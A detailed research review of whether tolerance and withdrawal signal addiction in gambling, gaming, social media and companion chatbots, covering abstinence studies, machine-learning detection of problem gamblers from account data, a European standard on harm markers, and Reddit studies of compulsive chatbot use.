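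The cause of the distress is also unclear. Blaszczynski and colleagues discuss a 1992 survey by Rosenthal and Lesieur, in which 65% of 222 pathological gamblers had at least one physical symptom when they tried to stop, most often insomnia. Only 2% of 104 people with drug dependence but no gambling disorder said the same about stopping gambling. The survey did not record how much the gamblers owed or allow for anxiety and depression, any of which could keep a person awake. Orford, Morison and Somers later compared 16 problem gamblers with 16 problem drinkers. They found withdrawal symptoms far less common among the gamblers, and attributed those the gamblers did have to losses, lack of money and the strain of keeping a secret. *A critical review of "Internet addiction" criteria with suggestions for the future* (2014) adds that nobody had demonstrated a biological change that would explain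 withdrawal from either gambling or internet use.

### Abstinence experiments with games and social media

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people to stop the behavior and questioning them every day. Many such experiments last a week. *Effects of a 7-Day Pornography Abstinence Period on Withdrawal-Related Symptoms* explains that most drug withdrawal syndromes begin and peak within the first seven days, so any behavioral equivalent should at least begin to appear by then. The study randomly assigned people to abstain or carry on as usual, because mood can change over a week for unrelated reasons.

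In *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, Wadsley and Ihssen (2023) followed 51 students at Durham University for 15 days. A third scored above a proposed cut-off for disordered social media use. The students used social media normally for the first few days, tried to abstain for a week and then resumed. Only seven abstained completely, but average daily use fell from 208 minutes to 35. The researchers prompted students through their phones three times a day to report their mood and craving, and analyzed replies from the 35 who answered often enough.

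Craving did not change significantly. Negative mood and boredom fell slightly during the week of abstinence, by 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations, although in the main analysis neither changed significantly across the three periods. Positive mood, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 48 before the week, 45 during it and 41 afterward. Only the fall from 45 to 41 was significant, and it came after the students could use social media again, when withdrawal should have eased. Students with more signs of problematic use did not have larger increases in craving or distress. Use did not rebound either, averaging 146 minutes a day after the break, well below the starting level.

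The researchers also measured motivation without asking about it. Students could win a few seconds on social media by pressing a key rapidly, and a harder version of the task won more time. After the week of abstinence, they made slightly fewer key presses than before, but the difference was not significant. These results count against a strong withdrawal syndrome in students like these but do not rule out a mild one. With 35 people, a before-and-after comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about half a standard deviation and could easily miss a smaller one. The study also had no control group, so the changes in mood may have had nothing to do with social media.

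Earlier experiments, which Wadsley and Ihssen review, had conflicting results. In one week-long study, craving and boredom rose, and about 60% of participants broke their abstinence at least once. In another, abstinence reduced stress more for problematic users than for others, which is the opposite of what one would expect from withdrawal. In a third, people who gave up Instagram for a week had better self-esteem and fewer depressive symptoms at the end, but so did a control group who kept using it. A fourth study assigned people to abstain for one to four weeks or not at all, and found no effect on daily well-being or loneliness. Most of these studies recruited ordinary users and did not measure problematic use, so they may have included few people likely to experience withdrawal.

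There is less evidence of withdrawal in gaming. *Ecological momentary assessment in internet gaming disorder* (2026) compared a week of restricted play with a week of unrestricted play in people with gaming disorder. Craving, stress and negative emotions were not significantly higher in the restricted week. Stress and negative emotions were lowest that week, though not significantly so. The study cites other work in which withdrawal symptoms had already declined after one day, so a weekly average could hide a short period of craving. Players in the study also kept some access to games, and those with none may react differently.

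### Other reasons to feel bad after stopping

A person who stops an activity may be upset for several reasons, and a question about irritability does not distinguish them. The simplest is ordinary frustration, such as a player's annoyance at having to leave a game in the middle of a match. King and colleagues cite an argument that problem gamers can have "withdrawal" symptoms even while playing, when they don't get a reward they want. Since these players have not stopped, it seems more accurate to call this frustration. To exclude such reactions, Wadsley and Ihssen suggest counting emotional changes as withdrawal only if they last for at least several hours or days.

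A person who used to spend four hours a day on something has those hours to fill, and may well feel bored and restless until they find a new pastime.

Giving up a social product can also cut people off from each other. *Fear of Missing Out, Mental Wellbeing, and Social Connectedness* describes a study of students who went without any media for 24 hours. Distress was their most common experience, and the paper suggests that this may have been because they lost messaging, which many young people regard as essential. The Durham students could keep using messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and their negative mood did not rise. The studies differed in other ways too, but this contrast would make sense if people mainly missed their friends.

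Finally, an activity may have been relieving an existing problem. If an anxious man gambles to calm himself, his anxiety will return when he stops. This is serious, but it isn't withdrawal in the drug sense, and there is no reason to expect it to fade within a week or two. An experiment could separate some of these explanations. It could test for boredom by giving some abstainers an enjoyable substitute, and for loneliness by giving others another way to reach the same friends, then seeing whether their distress disappears.

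*Conceptualization and Measurement of Withdrawal Symptoms in Gaming Disorder* presents a questionnaire that divides gamers' symptoms into three groups: motivational and cognitive, affective, and physical. People answer its items consistently, so it could help researchers compare studies. But because it measures how people feel, a bored or lonely player could score highly on some of the same items as a player in withdrawal.

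### Core and peripheral signs

People who are keen on an activity can show some signs of addiction without having a problem. In *Differentiating Computer-related Addictions And High Engagement*, Charlton and Danforth (2004) tested whether signs of enthusiasm could be separated from signs of addiction. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, on one survey about computing in general and another about an online role-playing game. In both, tolerance, euphoria and frequent thoughts about the activity seemed to indicate high engagement rather than addiction.

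*Distinguishing addiction and high engagement in the context of online game playing* (Charlton and Danforth, 2007) reports results for 442 players. The core signs, which grouped together as addiction, were conflict, withdrawal, relapse and *behavioral salience*, meaning that the activity dominates a person's behavior. The peripheral signs were tolerance, euphoria and *cognitive salience*, meaning that the activity dominates a person's thoughts. Players who met all the core criteria spent significantly more time playing each week than those who met only peripheral ones. The answers also suggested that players develop the peripheral signs first. That order is plausible, but the researchers surveyed players only once, so they could not confirm it.

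Tolerance can be peripheral to addiction even if addicted players have it, because many other players have it too, and they far outnumber the addicted ones. Lehenbauer-Baum and Fohringer (2015), in *Towards classification criteria for internet gaming disorder*, classified only 3.1% of their German *World of Warcraft* players as addicted. If 30 players in 1,000 are addicted, and 27 of them report tolerance along with 40% of the other 970, then 415 players report tolerance, and only 6.5% of these are addicted. Lehenbauer-Baum and Fohringer also concluded that tolerance is of limited use for classification.

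### What the expert panel decided

The 2021 survey by Castro-Calvo and colleagues covered both tolerance and withdrawal. The researchers looked for people who had treated gaming disorder or published on it, and their list of candidates included academics who had opposed recognizing the disorder. Of the 29 who took part, 12 worked in Europe, 11 in Asia, three in Australia, two in North America and one in Brazil. All but five had both clinical and research experience, and the clinicians had treated patients with gaming disorder for about eight years on average.

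The panel rated each criterion on how characteristic it is of the disorder (validity), how well it separates problematic from normal play (utility), and how well it predicts that the problem will persist or return (prognosis). A criterion passed on a measure if at least 80% of the panel rated it "very" or "extremely" important, and failed if 20% or fewer did. Percentages in between counted as no agreement. The table gives the final percentages for the nine proposed DSM-5 criteria.

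| Criterion | Validity | Utility | Prognosis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts to control play | 93% | 86% | 83% | accepted |
| Continued play despite known problems | 90% | 83% | 83% | accepted |
| Endangered or lost relationship, job or education | 93% | 86% | 86% | accepted |
| Loss of other interests | 83% | 55% | 59% | accepted on validity only |
| Preoccupation | 76% | 31% | 31% | no agreement |
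| Withdrawal | 31% | 31% | 31% | no agreement |
| Playing to escape a bad mood | 24% | 10% | 31% | rejected on utility only |
| Deceiving others | 10% | 17% | 14% | rejected |
| Tolerance | 7% | 10% | 3% | rejected |

No more than three of the 29 specialists rated tolerance highly on any measure. Nine rated withdrawal highly, which was well short of acceptance but not few enough for rejection. These counts leave out anyone who called a criterion "moderately important," so a low count does not mean the rest of the panel thought it irrelevant. Castro-Calvo and colleagues suggest that some members withheld high ratings because the evidence was inconclusive. The panel agreed with Charlton and Danforth about tolerance but did not endorse their view that withdrawal is a core sign.

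### The case for keeping both signs

The case for tolerance and withdrawal as signs of compulsive use is strongest in gambling. DSM-5 lists both as criteria for gambling disorder, and the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a widely used nine-item questionnaire, has an item on tolerance. *Development of the Online Problem Gaming Behavior Index* notes that this is one of only two items about what gamblers do. Rising stakes matter whatever the motive, because a person who doubles every bet and plays as often as before will, on average, lose money twice as fast.

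Evidence also links withdrawal to more severe gambling problems. *Network analysis of DSM-5 criteria for gambling disorder* examined how the nine criteria are related in a large group of patients seeking treatment. Withdrawal had the strongest connections to the other criteria in both men and women, and tolerance came second among men. The study proposes that many patients gamble to avoid the discomfort of not gambling. *Problematic Online Gaming and Gambling Among First-Year University Students* cites earlier studies in which withdrawal was good at identifying severe cases. In its own sample, withdrawal was common among problem gamblers, but chasing losses was more common.

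This is a good reason to ask gamblers about withdrawal, but it is weaker evidence that withdrawal can identify a disorder. Everyone in the network study already had a gambling disorder, so the study could not show whether withdrawal separates patients from people who just gamble a lot. The link with severity is also partly built into the definition, because DSM-5 grades severity by the number of symptoms: four or five are mild, six or seven moderate, and eight or nine severe. Any symptom that tends to occur with the others will therefore be associated with higher severity. A more convincing test would compare withdrawal with something outside the symptom list, such as debts or later relapse.

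### What this means for other products

Researchers have less evidence about most products than about gambling, and tolerance and withdrawal are even easier to misread when the product is social. Wadsley and Ihssen cite a study in which Satchell and colleagues applied the usual criteria for social media addiction to offline social life and classified 69% of people as addicted to spending time with their friends. Most people want to see more of a new friend as they grow closer, and miss that friend when they are apart. Users of a companion chatbot may feel the same way about it without having lost control of their use.

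Longer sessions or distress during an outage are a reason to find out more, but neither is enough to conclude that use is compulsive. That judgment also requires knowing whether the person has tried and failed to cut down, and how the activity has affected their sleep, work, finances or relationships. Use can also be a serious problem without either sign. Someone might use a product for the same three hours a night for a year and feel calm on days without it, yet have lost their job because of those hours and repeatedly failed to cut them down.

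## How well do account records identify people with gambling, gaming or social-media problems?

A company knows when a customer logged in, what they did and what they paid, but it rarely knows whether they have tried to cut down or how the activity affects the rest of their life. Gambling researchers have been trying since the 2000s to infer such things from account records. Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka (2025), in *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm*, found 31 academic studies of this kind of inference from the previous ten years, along with 11 systems built by gambling companies or their suppliers. At least 11 European countries have rules or principles that call for operators to look for customers in trouble.

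### How researchers build a detector

Raw account records are too detailed to use directly. In one dataset from British Columbia, 30,902 customers placed 575 million bets in a year, or about 18,600 each. So researchers first reduce each account to a set of markers, such as deposits per day, average session length, or how much a player's stakes vary. Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues (2025) report in *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* that academic studies have used 65 kinds of marker. These fall into five groups: betting, payments, engagement (when, how often and how broadly a person plays), use of safety tools such as deposit limits, and personal details such as age.

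Next, the researchers need an outcome for the model to predict. Interviewing thousands of players would be very expensive, so they use a substitute. The most direct is the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a nine-question survey scored from 0 to 27, on which 8 or more indicates problem gambling. Other studies use self-exclusion, in which players ban themselves from a site for a fixed period, or the reason a player gave for closing an account.

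The researchers then train a model on the markers and outcomes of some players. Logistic regression, the simplest common method, gives each marker a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. A random forest builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their predictions. Finally, the researchers test the model on players left out of the training, because a model can fit accidental patterns in its training data that do not occur elsewhere.

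*Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the percentage of people with the problem whom the model flags. *Specificity* is the percentage of people without the problem whom it does not flag. Both depend on how high a score must be to trigger a flag. A lower threshold catches more problem gamblers but also flags more people without a problem. The *area under the curve*, or AUC, summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of unaffected people wrongly flagged. An AUC of 0.75 means that the model gives a randomly chosen problem gambler a higher score than a randomly chosen player without a gambling problem 75% of the time. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

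### Models tested against a questionnaire

Auer and Griffiths (2026), in *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, studied customers of a North American site that offers lotteries, casino games, bingo and sports betting, using their PGSI answers and their account records from the preceding 30 days. They excluded anyone who answered the nine PGSI questions in under a minute, which left 1,611 people, of whom 209 (13%) scored 8 or more. Auer works for Neccton, a company in the player-tracking business, and Griffiths is the author of the six components model.

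They also removed the 648 customers who played only lotteries, because just 6.3% of them had a gambling problem and a model could have done well by learning to recognize lottery-only players. They used 80% of the remaining 963 players for training and 20% for testing.

Logistic regression did best, with an AUC of 0.789, followed by random forest at 0.776. The strongest markers included the number of deposits per day and per session, the amount bet on casino and lottery games, and the player's age. Repeated deposits within a session can show that a player has run out of money and is chasing losses.

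The published percentages for all five methods are consistent with a test group of 193 players, 29 of whom were problem gamblers. The table converts these percentages into numbers of players and adds a baseline that flags no one.

| Method | Problem gamblers caught (of 29) | Others wrongly flagged (of 164) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 15 | 50 | 67% |
| Decision tree | 9 | 28 | 75% |
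| Gradient boosting | 5 | 9 | 83% |
| Random forest | 3 | 8 | 82% |
| Support vector machine | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| Flagging nobody | 0 | 0 | 85% |

Accuracy, the share of all players classified correctly, is a poor guide because the useless model has the highest. Logistic regression had a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of about 70%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged players who really had a problem, was 23%. Random forest ranked players almost as well but caught only three problem gamblers, because few of its scores were high enough to trigger a flag. A lower threshold would have caught more. All these figures are rough because the test included only 29 problem gamblers. The true sensitivity of the logistic regression could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 69%.

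Heirene, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, surveyed 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites and also used a PGSI score of 8 as the cut-off. Models based on account records alone had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.75. The strongest markers were age, deposits per active day, average stake and days since the last bet. Six months of records worked no better than 30 days, which suggests an operator could start looking for problems soon after a customer joins.

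The researchers then added two survey answers, how many gambling accounts the customer held and how satisfied they were with their gambling, which raised the AUC to 0.85. According to the University of Sydney's summary of the study, satisfaction accounted for most of this increase. Adding the number of accounts alone hardly helped, even though an operator normally cannot see what its customers do on other sites. The summary reports sensitivity of 65–76%, specificity of 71–84% and precision of 33–50%.

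The improvement from asking about satisfaction is useful in practice, because one short question is easy to add to an app. But it is less impressive as a prediction, because the model is partly using one opinion to predict another. The PGSI asks people whether they feel guilty about their gambling and whether they think they have a problem, and anyone who says yes is likely to be dissatisfied with their gambling too.

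Among the large questionnaire studies, one from Quebec reported the highest figures. For *Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System*, Murch, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) collected PGSI answers and a year of account data from 9,145 users of the provincial gambling site in 2019 and from 11,258 users in 2022. In both years, their system correctly identified 82% of the users who scored 8 or more. It also correctly classified 72% of the other users in 2019 and 74% in 2022. Frequent deposits were again an important marker, as was week-to-week variation in the amount bet.

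Auer and Griffiths think this performance may partly reflect who was in the sample. A single bet during the year was enough to qualify, so many low-scoring users may have been almost inactive and therefore easy to tell apart from heavy gamblers. It is harder to find the people with a problem among those who gamble a lot. The stability between 2019 and 2022 is encouraging, but Ajhari, Aji and colleagues (2026), in *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, warn that betting patterns change over time and that models become less reliable without regular updates.

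Models are also less accurate for people at intermediate levels of risk. Auer and Griffiths describe a French study by Perrot and colleagues that sorted 8,172 people who played poker or bet on sports or horse races into four levels of risk. The model correctly classified 84% of those with no problem and 85% of problem gamblers, but only 24% of the low-risk group and 12% of the moderate-risk group. This is a serious limitation if the purpose is to help people before their gambling becomes severe.

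Another weakness of questionnaires is that most customers ignore them. PwC (2017) sent one to more than 160,000 customers of four large British operators and received about 10,000 responses. A model trained on the 6% who responded may work less well for the other 94%, particularly if people with serious problems are less willing to answer.

### Why self-exclusion is an imperfect substitute

Self-exclusion avoids the problem of response rates, because the operator already has a record of it for every customer. In *Using machine learning to predict self-exclusion status in online gamblers*, Finkenwirth, MacDonald and colleagues (2020) used the British Columbia data to compare 2,157 players with a record of self-exclusion to 17,526 without one, after leaving out anyone with fewer than 200 bets in the year. A random forest using 20 markers of how often, how heavily and how variably people gambled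 reached an AUC of 0.75. The strongest marker was variance in the amount of money bet per session.

Some of the players had excluded themselves before the year began and had since returned, so the model was recognizing people with a history of self-exclusion. The result therefore does not show that the model can predict self-exclusion. Marionneau and colleagues found that most models in the field likewise identify harm that has already happened.

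There is good evidence that many self-excluders have a gambling problem. Finkenwirth and colleagues cite a survey in which 74% of 269 people in British Columbia's program met the PGSI threshold, and another in which 76% of 259 people who had excluded themselves from a European website met criteria for problem gambling. But about a quarter of each group did not. Only a small minority of problem gamblers seem to exclude themselves, so the comparison group contains problem gamblers too, and correctly flagging one of them is counted as an error.

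Catania and Griffiths (2021), in *Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling*, examined 7,732 British customers of Unibet who had excluded themselves for six months. Half had done so within seven days of registering, and 19% had less than a day of gambling activity. Another 141 customers had told the company they were addicted and had their accounts closed. On average, they had spent three to 13 times as much as the self-excluders, depending on how long the self-excluders had been active.

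Catania and Griffiths conclude that self-exclusion is not a reliable stand-in for problem gambling. (Catania worked for Unibet's parent company.) Some people exclude themselves for other reasons. In an earlier study that the paper cites, 26% of self-excluders said they were annoyed with the operator. But a person who spends little on one site may still have a gambling problem. For example, someone who is trying to quit might open an account in a weak moment, regret it and block themselves the same evening. Their problem may be severe, but the operator would have almost no record of it, and no model could learn much from the account.

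The choice of comparison group also affects how well these methods appear to work. Finkenwirth and colleagues describe a study by Philander that compared people who closed their accounts because of gambling problems with people who closed them for other reasons. Nine different methods achieved AUCs between 0.50 and 0.55, little better than guessing. A later study by Percy and colleagues compared self-excluders with ordinary customers and achieved an AUC of 0.79. A model that separates these two groups may partly be detecting that a person is about to leave or has been unusually active, whatever the reason.

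A model can also score well because its outcome is easy to predict. *Revolutionizing Responsible Gaming* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.982 and a sensitivity of 92% for predicting operator-imposed exclusion in data on 145,545 players. If the operator decides whom to exclude by looking at deposits, losses and playing time, a model given the same information largely learns to copy the operator's decisions. It could do this almost perfectly and still miss every problem gambler the operator misses.

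Gambling companies often advertise their risk-detection systems with a single accuracy figure. Ghaharian and colleagues list claims of more than 80%, 87% and more than 90%. They point out that no one can compare these figures without knowing how each company defined risk, how common risk was in the sample and whether the company tested its system on new players. Because the field has no shared test dataset, they think an operator could find out which system works best for it only by building or buying them all.

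Evidence from questionnaires suggests that account records are moderately useful for identifying people with these problems. The records can help an operator decide whom to contact first, but they are not good enough to justify telling a customer that they have a disorder. If a model does not flag a customer, that is only weak evidence that the customer has no problem.

### The European standard on markers of harm

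In October 2025 the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) approved EN 18144, a common list of markers for online gambling. The European Gaming and Betting Association, an industry body, had proposed the idea in 2022 and took part in the work along with national authorities. The list has nine groups, which Gaming Intelligence's *New standard identifies nine core markers that could predict risky gambling behaviour* describes in roughly these terms:

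1. changes in how much or how often a player stakes;
2. speed or intensity of play;
3. frequency and size of deposits, including failed ones;
4. withdrawals, including those the player cancels before the money arrives;
5. contact that the player starts with the operator;
6. length of sessions and time of day;
7. use of several gambling products;
8. changes to safety tools, such as limits and self-exclusion;
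9. net losses and their course over time.

The official text, CEN's *Online gambling* (2025), calls this a minimum set and encourages operators to add to it. Operators must compare each player with other players and with the player's own past. Weekly stakes of €300 may be normal on a site where many people bet that much, but they are a sharp change for a customer who usually bets €30. Operators must also consider the markers together, for example by adding up points for each one or by feeding them all into a machine-learning model.

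Researchers have not agreed on the definitions that even a standard this basic requires, such as when a session ends. The standard ends a session after five minutes without a bet. Auer and Griffiths used 15 minutes, and Finkenwirth and colleagues give 30 minutes as an example. Someone who bets at 8:00, 8:10 and 8:30 has had three sessions under the five-minute rule, two under the 15-minute rule and one under the 30-minute rule, so average session length and deposits per session are not comparable between studies that use different gaps.

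CEN's members, the national standards bodies of 34 countries, had to adopt the standard as a national standard by May 2026, but gambling companies do not have to follow it unless a regulator chooses to make all or part of it compulsory.

The CEN standard also sets no thresholds and does not specify what an operator should do for a player at risk. CEN notes that any limit, on one marker or a combination, will wrongly flag some people, such as players who are rich or have had a raise. It adds that the standard is not a clinical assessment of gambling disorder and that following it does not guarantee a good policy. Countries also regulate gambling very differently, so agreeing on a single set of thresholds would have been difficult.

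The standard sets no thresholds, so it controls which data a company analyzes but not how readily it acts. Two operators could both comply by computing the same nine groups of markers, even if one contacted a customer after losses of €500 and the other waited until €50,000. Thresholds can be so high that they are almost irrelevant. Marionneau and colleagues cite a study of two samples of sports bettors in which fewer than 1% ever exceeded any of the risk-score thresholds under evaluation. The standard's main benefit is that operators who adopt it can no longer claim that they didn't examine the data.

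### Hours in games and on social media

Most of the nine groups involve money. Video games and social networks have some equivalents, such as spending on loot boxes, but many people who struggle with these products pay little or nothing. Researchers have therefore relied mainly on how long people play or scroll, which for years they measured by asking them.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry et al., 2021) combined 106 comparisons between the use people reported and the use their devices or accounts recorded. Self-reports were rarely accurate, and the correlation was only 0.38, so reported use accounted for about 14% of the variation in recorded use. This casts doubt on many surveys that link hours of use to mental health, and is a strong reason to prefer logs.

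Better logs will not solve the whole problem, because in the same meta-analysis, scores on questionnaires about problematic use had a correlation of just 0.25 with logged use. If both measures followed a normal distribution, someone in the top 5% for problematic use would have more logged hours than someone in the other 95% about 65% of the time (an AUC of 0.65). The gambling models tested against a questionnaire had AUCs of 0.74 or higher. This comparison somewhat favors the gambling models, because they combine many markers and this calculation uses only one. It also assumes that the questionnaires measure problematic use accurately, although some of them count tolerance.

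Game companies hold exact records of play, known as telemetry, and a few have shared them. Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021), in *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, surveyed players of *Animal Crossing: New Horizons* and *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville* and linked their answers to the companies' logs. Those who had played more reported slightly better well-being. This was a single survey, so it can't show whether playing improved well-being or happier people had more time or inclination to play.

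Vuorre and colleagues (2022) followed up with a much larger study, *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*. Seven publishers provided six weeks of records for 38,935 players, who answered questions about their well-being three times. Changes in playing time had little or no effect on later well-being. The researchers estimated that an average player would need to play about ten more hours a day than usual to notice a difference in well-being.

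Each publisher's records covered one game, so a player who switched to another title would have appeared to stop playing. Ballou and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being in casual adult Nintendo players* by using records of 703 American adults across 150 Nintendo Switch games, covering more than 140,000 hours. Playing time did not predict well-being over periods from an hour to a year. Well-being was related to whether players felt that gaming fitted well into their lives.

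These studies report averages, so they could miss a small group of players who come to serious harm. If 2% of players deteriorate while the rest are unaffected or slightly happier, the average will barely move. The studies do show that an hour of play is not harmful in itself for most people, so a company that flagged everyone above some number of hours would mostly flag people who are fine.

More detailed records may identify problematic use better than total time does. In *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), Cheng, Burke and Davis, who worked at Facebook, linked a survey of 20,000 American users to the company's logs. They counted use as problematic if people reported both a lack of control and a serious effect on their sleep, work or relationships, which is close to the definition of addiction used for other activities. About 3.1% of users met this definition.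 They spent more time on Facebook than other users, particularly at night, with a larger share of it spent looking at profiles and a smaller share on the news feed. Late-night use is more informative than total use because it can directly displace sleep, though a night-shift worker's log would look similar.

### Why gambling is the easier case

Losing money is one of the main harms of gambling, and operators record it. If a customer loses £5,000 in a month, the operator can see that this might matter without a theory of addiction. It needs to know only whether the customer can afford the loss, which can be a pressing question when the amount is large. In March 2025 the UK Gambling Commission fined Corbett Bookmakers about £700,000. One of the failings it identified was that the company had not recognized that a customer who staked £23,674 in 13 days might be at risk.

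This advantage is limited because operators usually don't know a customer's income, debts or losses on other sites. As Ghaharian and colleagues stress, identical records can therefore represent very different levels of risk. Information about how people gamble is also useful. Auer and Griffiths found that adding the amounts players bet, deposited and lost did not improve a model that already had behavioral markers such as session length and the number of deposits. Their comparison is not very reliable, because they report that the model fitted worse with the added amounts, which cannot happen when both versions are properly fitted to the same players. But several studies find frequent deposits and erratic betting among the strongest markers, and these describe how a person gambles as well as how much.

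An hour of conversation is a loss only if it displaces something the person needed or would have preferred to do. Ghaharian and colleagues make this point even about gambling: long hours may be a harmless hobby for one player, while another plays to escape distress and misses work because of it. With chatbots, a threshold of three hours a day would have flagged Ruth during the year she had no problems, and missed Vasiliu's patient with the five virtual lovers, who came to harm at two hours a day.

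Chatbot providers have the text of users' conversations, a source of evidence that gambling operators mostly lack. A user may tell the chatbot that they have not slept, or that they deleted the app last week and came back. The closest parallel in gambling is correspondence with customer service, though most gamblers seldom write to the operator. Finkenwirth and colleagues cite a study that analyzed customers' emails to distinguish self-excluders from other customers, with an AUC of 0.78.

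## What do chatbot users report about compulsive use?

Researchers outside the chatbot companies can rarely read private conversations, so most of what they know about compulsive use comes from public forum posts and questionnaires. A post can describe someone's struggle to stop in detail, but people who are content with their chatbot have little reason to write about quitting it, so posts can't show how common such struggles are. Questionnaires also reach ordinary users, but someone who just finds the chatbot useful would answer "yes" to many of the questions.

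### Self-described addiction on Reddit

Shen and colleagues took their 334 Reddit entries from 14 forums about AI, addiction or general advice. They found the forums by searching for terms such as "addiction," "hooked" and "obsession," used a program to rank posts by relevance, and added up to three popular comments per post. Three coders then read the entries. At first they often disagreed about people who discussed chatbot addiction without saying they had experienced it, so they restricted the study to first-person accounts. Agreement between the coders rose from 0.69 to 0.78, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

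The coders sorted 224 of the entries into three types. The largest, Escapist Roleplay, had 125 entries about users who lose themselves in stories and fictional characters, some of whom already had trouble with excessive daydreaming. In the 86 entries labeled Pseudosocial Companion, the user had come to treat the chatbot as a partner, friend or relative, often out of loneliness. The other 13, labeled Epistemic Rabbit Hole, described people who ask question after question and neglect other things. A long romance with a television character could count as both role-play and companionship, and in such cases the coders discussed which type was the main one. The exact proportions therefore mean little, but the number of role-players is notable because most earlier research concentrated on companionship.

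Only 197 entries mentioned a symptom. Among these, 109 (55%) described salience, 63 (32%) conflict with other parts of life, 45 (23%) relapse and 38 (19%) withdrawal. Conflict and relapse are the most relevant to compulsive use. One person had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account but still could not stop. Another reinstalled a chatbot app in a doctor's waiting room, spent 25 minutes in a role-play, felt guilty and sick, and uninstalled it again.

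Some users also said what had helped. Of 28 who had simply tried to stop or cut down, 13 found it helpful and 15 did not. Character.AI, a service on which people chat with fictional characters, made leaving harder for some by warning them that deleting an account would erase "the love that we shared." Substitutes seemed to work better for role-players, who described hobbies or similar pastimes, such as writing stories, as helpful in 18 of 19 entries. Seeking out real people helped all four users of the companion type who tried it and none of the three role-players. The samples are tiny, but the chatbot may have been meeting a particular need, and people may find it easier to stop when something else meets it.

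### Teenagers on the Character.AI forum

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, studied a single Reddit forum. Character.AI accepted users as young as 13 at the time, and began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. The researchers searched for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 containing words such as "addict," "obsess" and "quit." From 5,535 posts, a small OpenAI model used the text alone to pick out those that seemed to be by 13- to 17-year-olds. A manual check left 318 posts from 291 accounts. One researcher coded them all for signs of addiction, using Griffiths's six components.

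The teenagers had mostly started using Character.AI for emotional reasons. They described the chatbot as a way of coping in 39 posts and as a remedy for loneliness in 24. Ten posts mentioned creative work and eight mentioned boredom. Sixty posts (19%) expressed frustration at being unable to stop, and 40 (13%) described putting Character.AI ahead of everything else. One teenager skipped classes to use it. Another stayed in bed, missed meals and slept badly. Fifteen posts (5%) described quitting and coming back. That is a small share for a search that included the word "quit," but some posters may have relapsed without mentioning it.

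Several codes are broader than the components they represent. "Conflict" includes wondering whether one's use is normal. Under "withdrawal," 22 posts were complaints about updates that had removed features or characters, and only five described dwelling on the chatbot after quitting. A teenager upset that a favorite character has vanished may be grieving or annoyed, but has not tried to stop using the chatbot.

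As on the other forums, some posts (18) linked reduced use to new friends, relationships or other priorities. Another 17 said that stricter content filters had made the conversations dull.

### Labels from a language model

Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected a far larger sample for *Frictionless Love*, 248,830 posts from seven forums about AI companions, 62% from the Replika forum. But they looked for signs of addiction only in the 8,207 exchanges between a person and a chatbot that a language model, Llama 3.3, extracted from these posts. The model assigned each exchange one of ten roles, such as friend, romantic partner or coach, and then labeled it for six signs adapted from Griffiths's components.

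Mood modification was the most common sign in every role, at 38% of exchanges with romantic partners. "Life disruption," which covers damage to relationships, work and personal goals, was more frequent with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). It seems odd that the rate was higher for coaches than for romantic partners. One possible explanation is that people who want coaching write about problems they already have, and the model classifies those problems as caused by the chatbot.

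The criteria for the labels are also loose. In one of the researchers' examples, a user sent a companion a picture of a burrito and was then blushing and distracted at work. This counts as both mood modification and salience, though someone texting a new boyfriend might describe the same experience. Human annotators checked a sample of 40 exchanges and found the model's addiction labels correct 80% of the time. The percentages are better read as a rough guide to what people discuss in each role than as rates of addiction.

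The forum studies are not fully independent either, because Agarwal's team and Namvarpour's both used posts from the Character.AI forum. Both teams also quote almost the same sentence, about feeling anxious when offline and guilty when chatting, but Namvarpour and colleagues attribute it to a teenager on that forum, while Agarwal and colleagues attribute it to a member of a forum about AI boyfriends.

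### Do users need more and more?

The studies disagree about tolerance. Namvarpour and colleagues write that many posts suggested it, while Shen and colleagues did not observe it in the usual sense of needing more time for the same effect. Some users in Shen's study did spend more time with chatbots, but a more prominent pattern was broader use, with users opening several conversations at once, bringing a wider range of tasks, or seeking different kinds of support.

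| Study | Material | Who assigned the labels | What counted as tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 334 entries from 14 forums | three people | more time for the same effect | not observed |
| Namvarpour and colleagues | 318 posts by teenagers | one person | use that grew from a casual start, or a need for more | 13 posts and 5 posts |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 8,207 exchanges from seven forums | a language model | attachment to the chatbot | 15% of exchanges with romantic partners |

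Much of this disagreement is about what "tolerance" means. The study of teenagers found evidence of it in at most 18 posts (6%), and the examples mostly show increasing use rather than tolerance. One teenager went from occasional to daily use while becoming depressed, which suggests a greater need for comfort rather than less comfort from each conversation. Another reported 89 hours of screen time in one week, which is alarming but doesn't show whether less time used to be enough.

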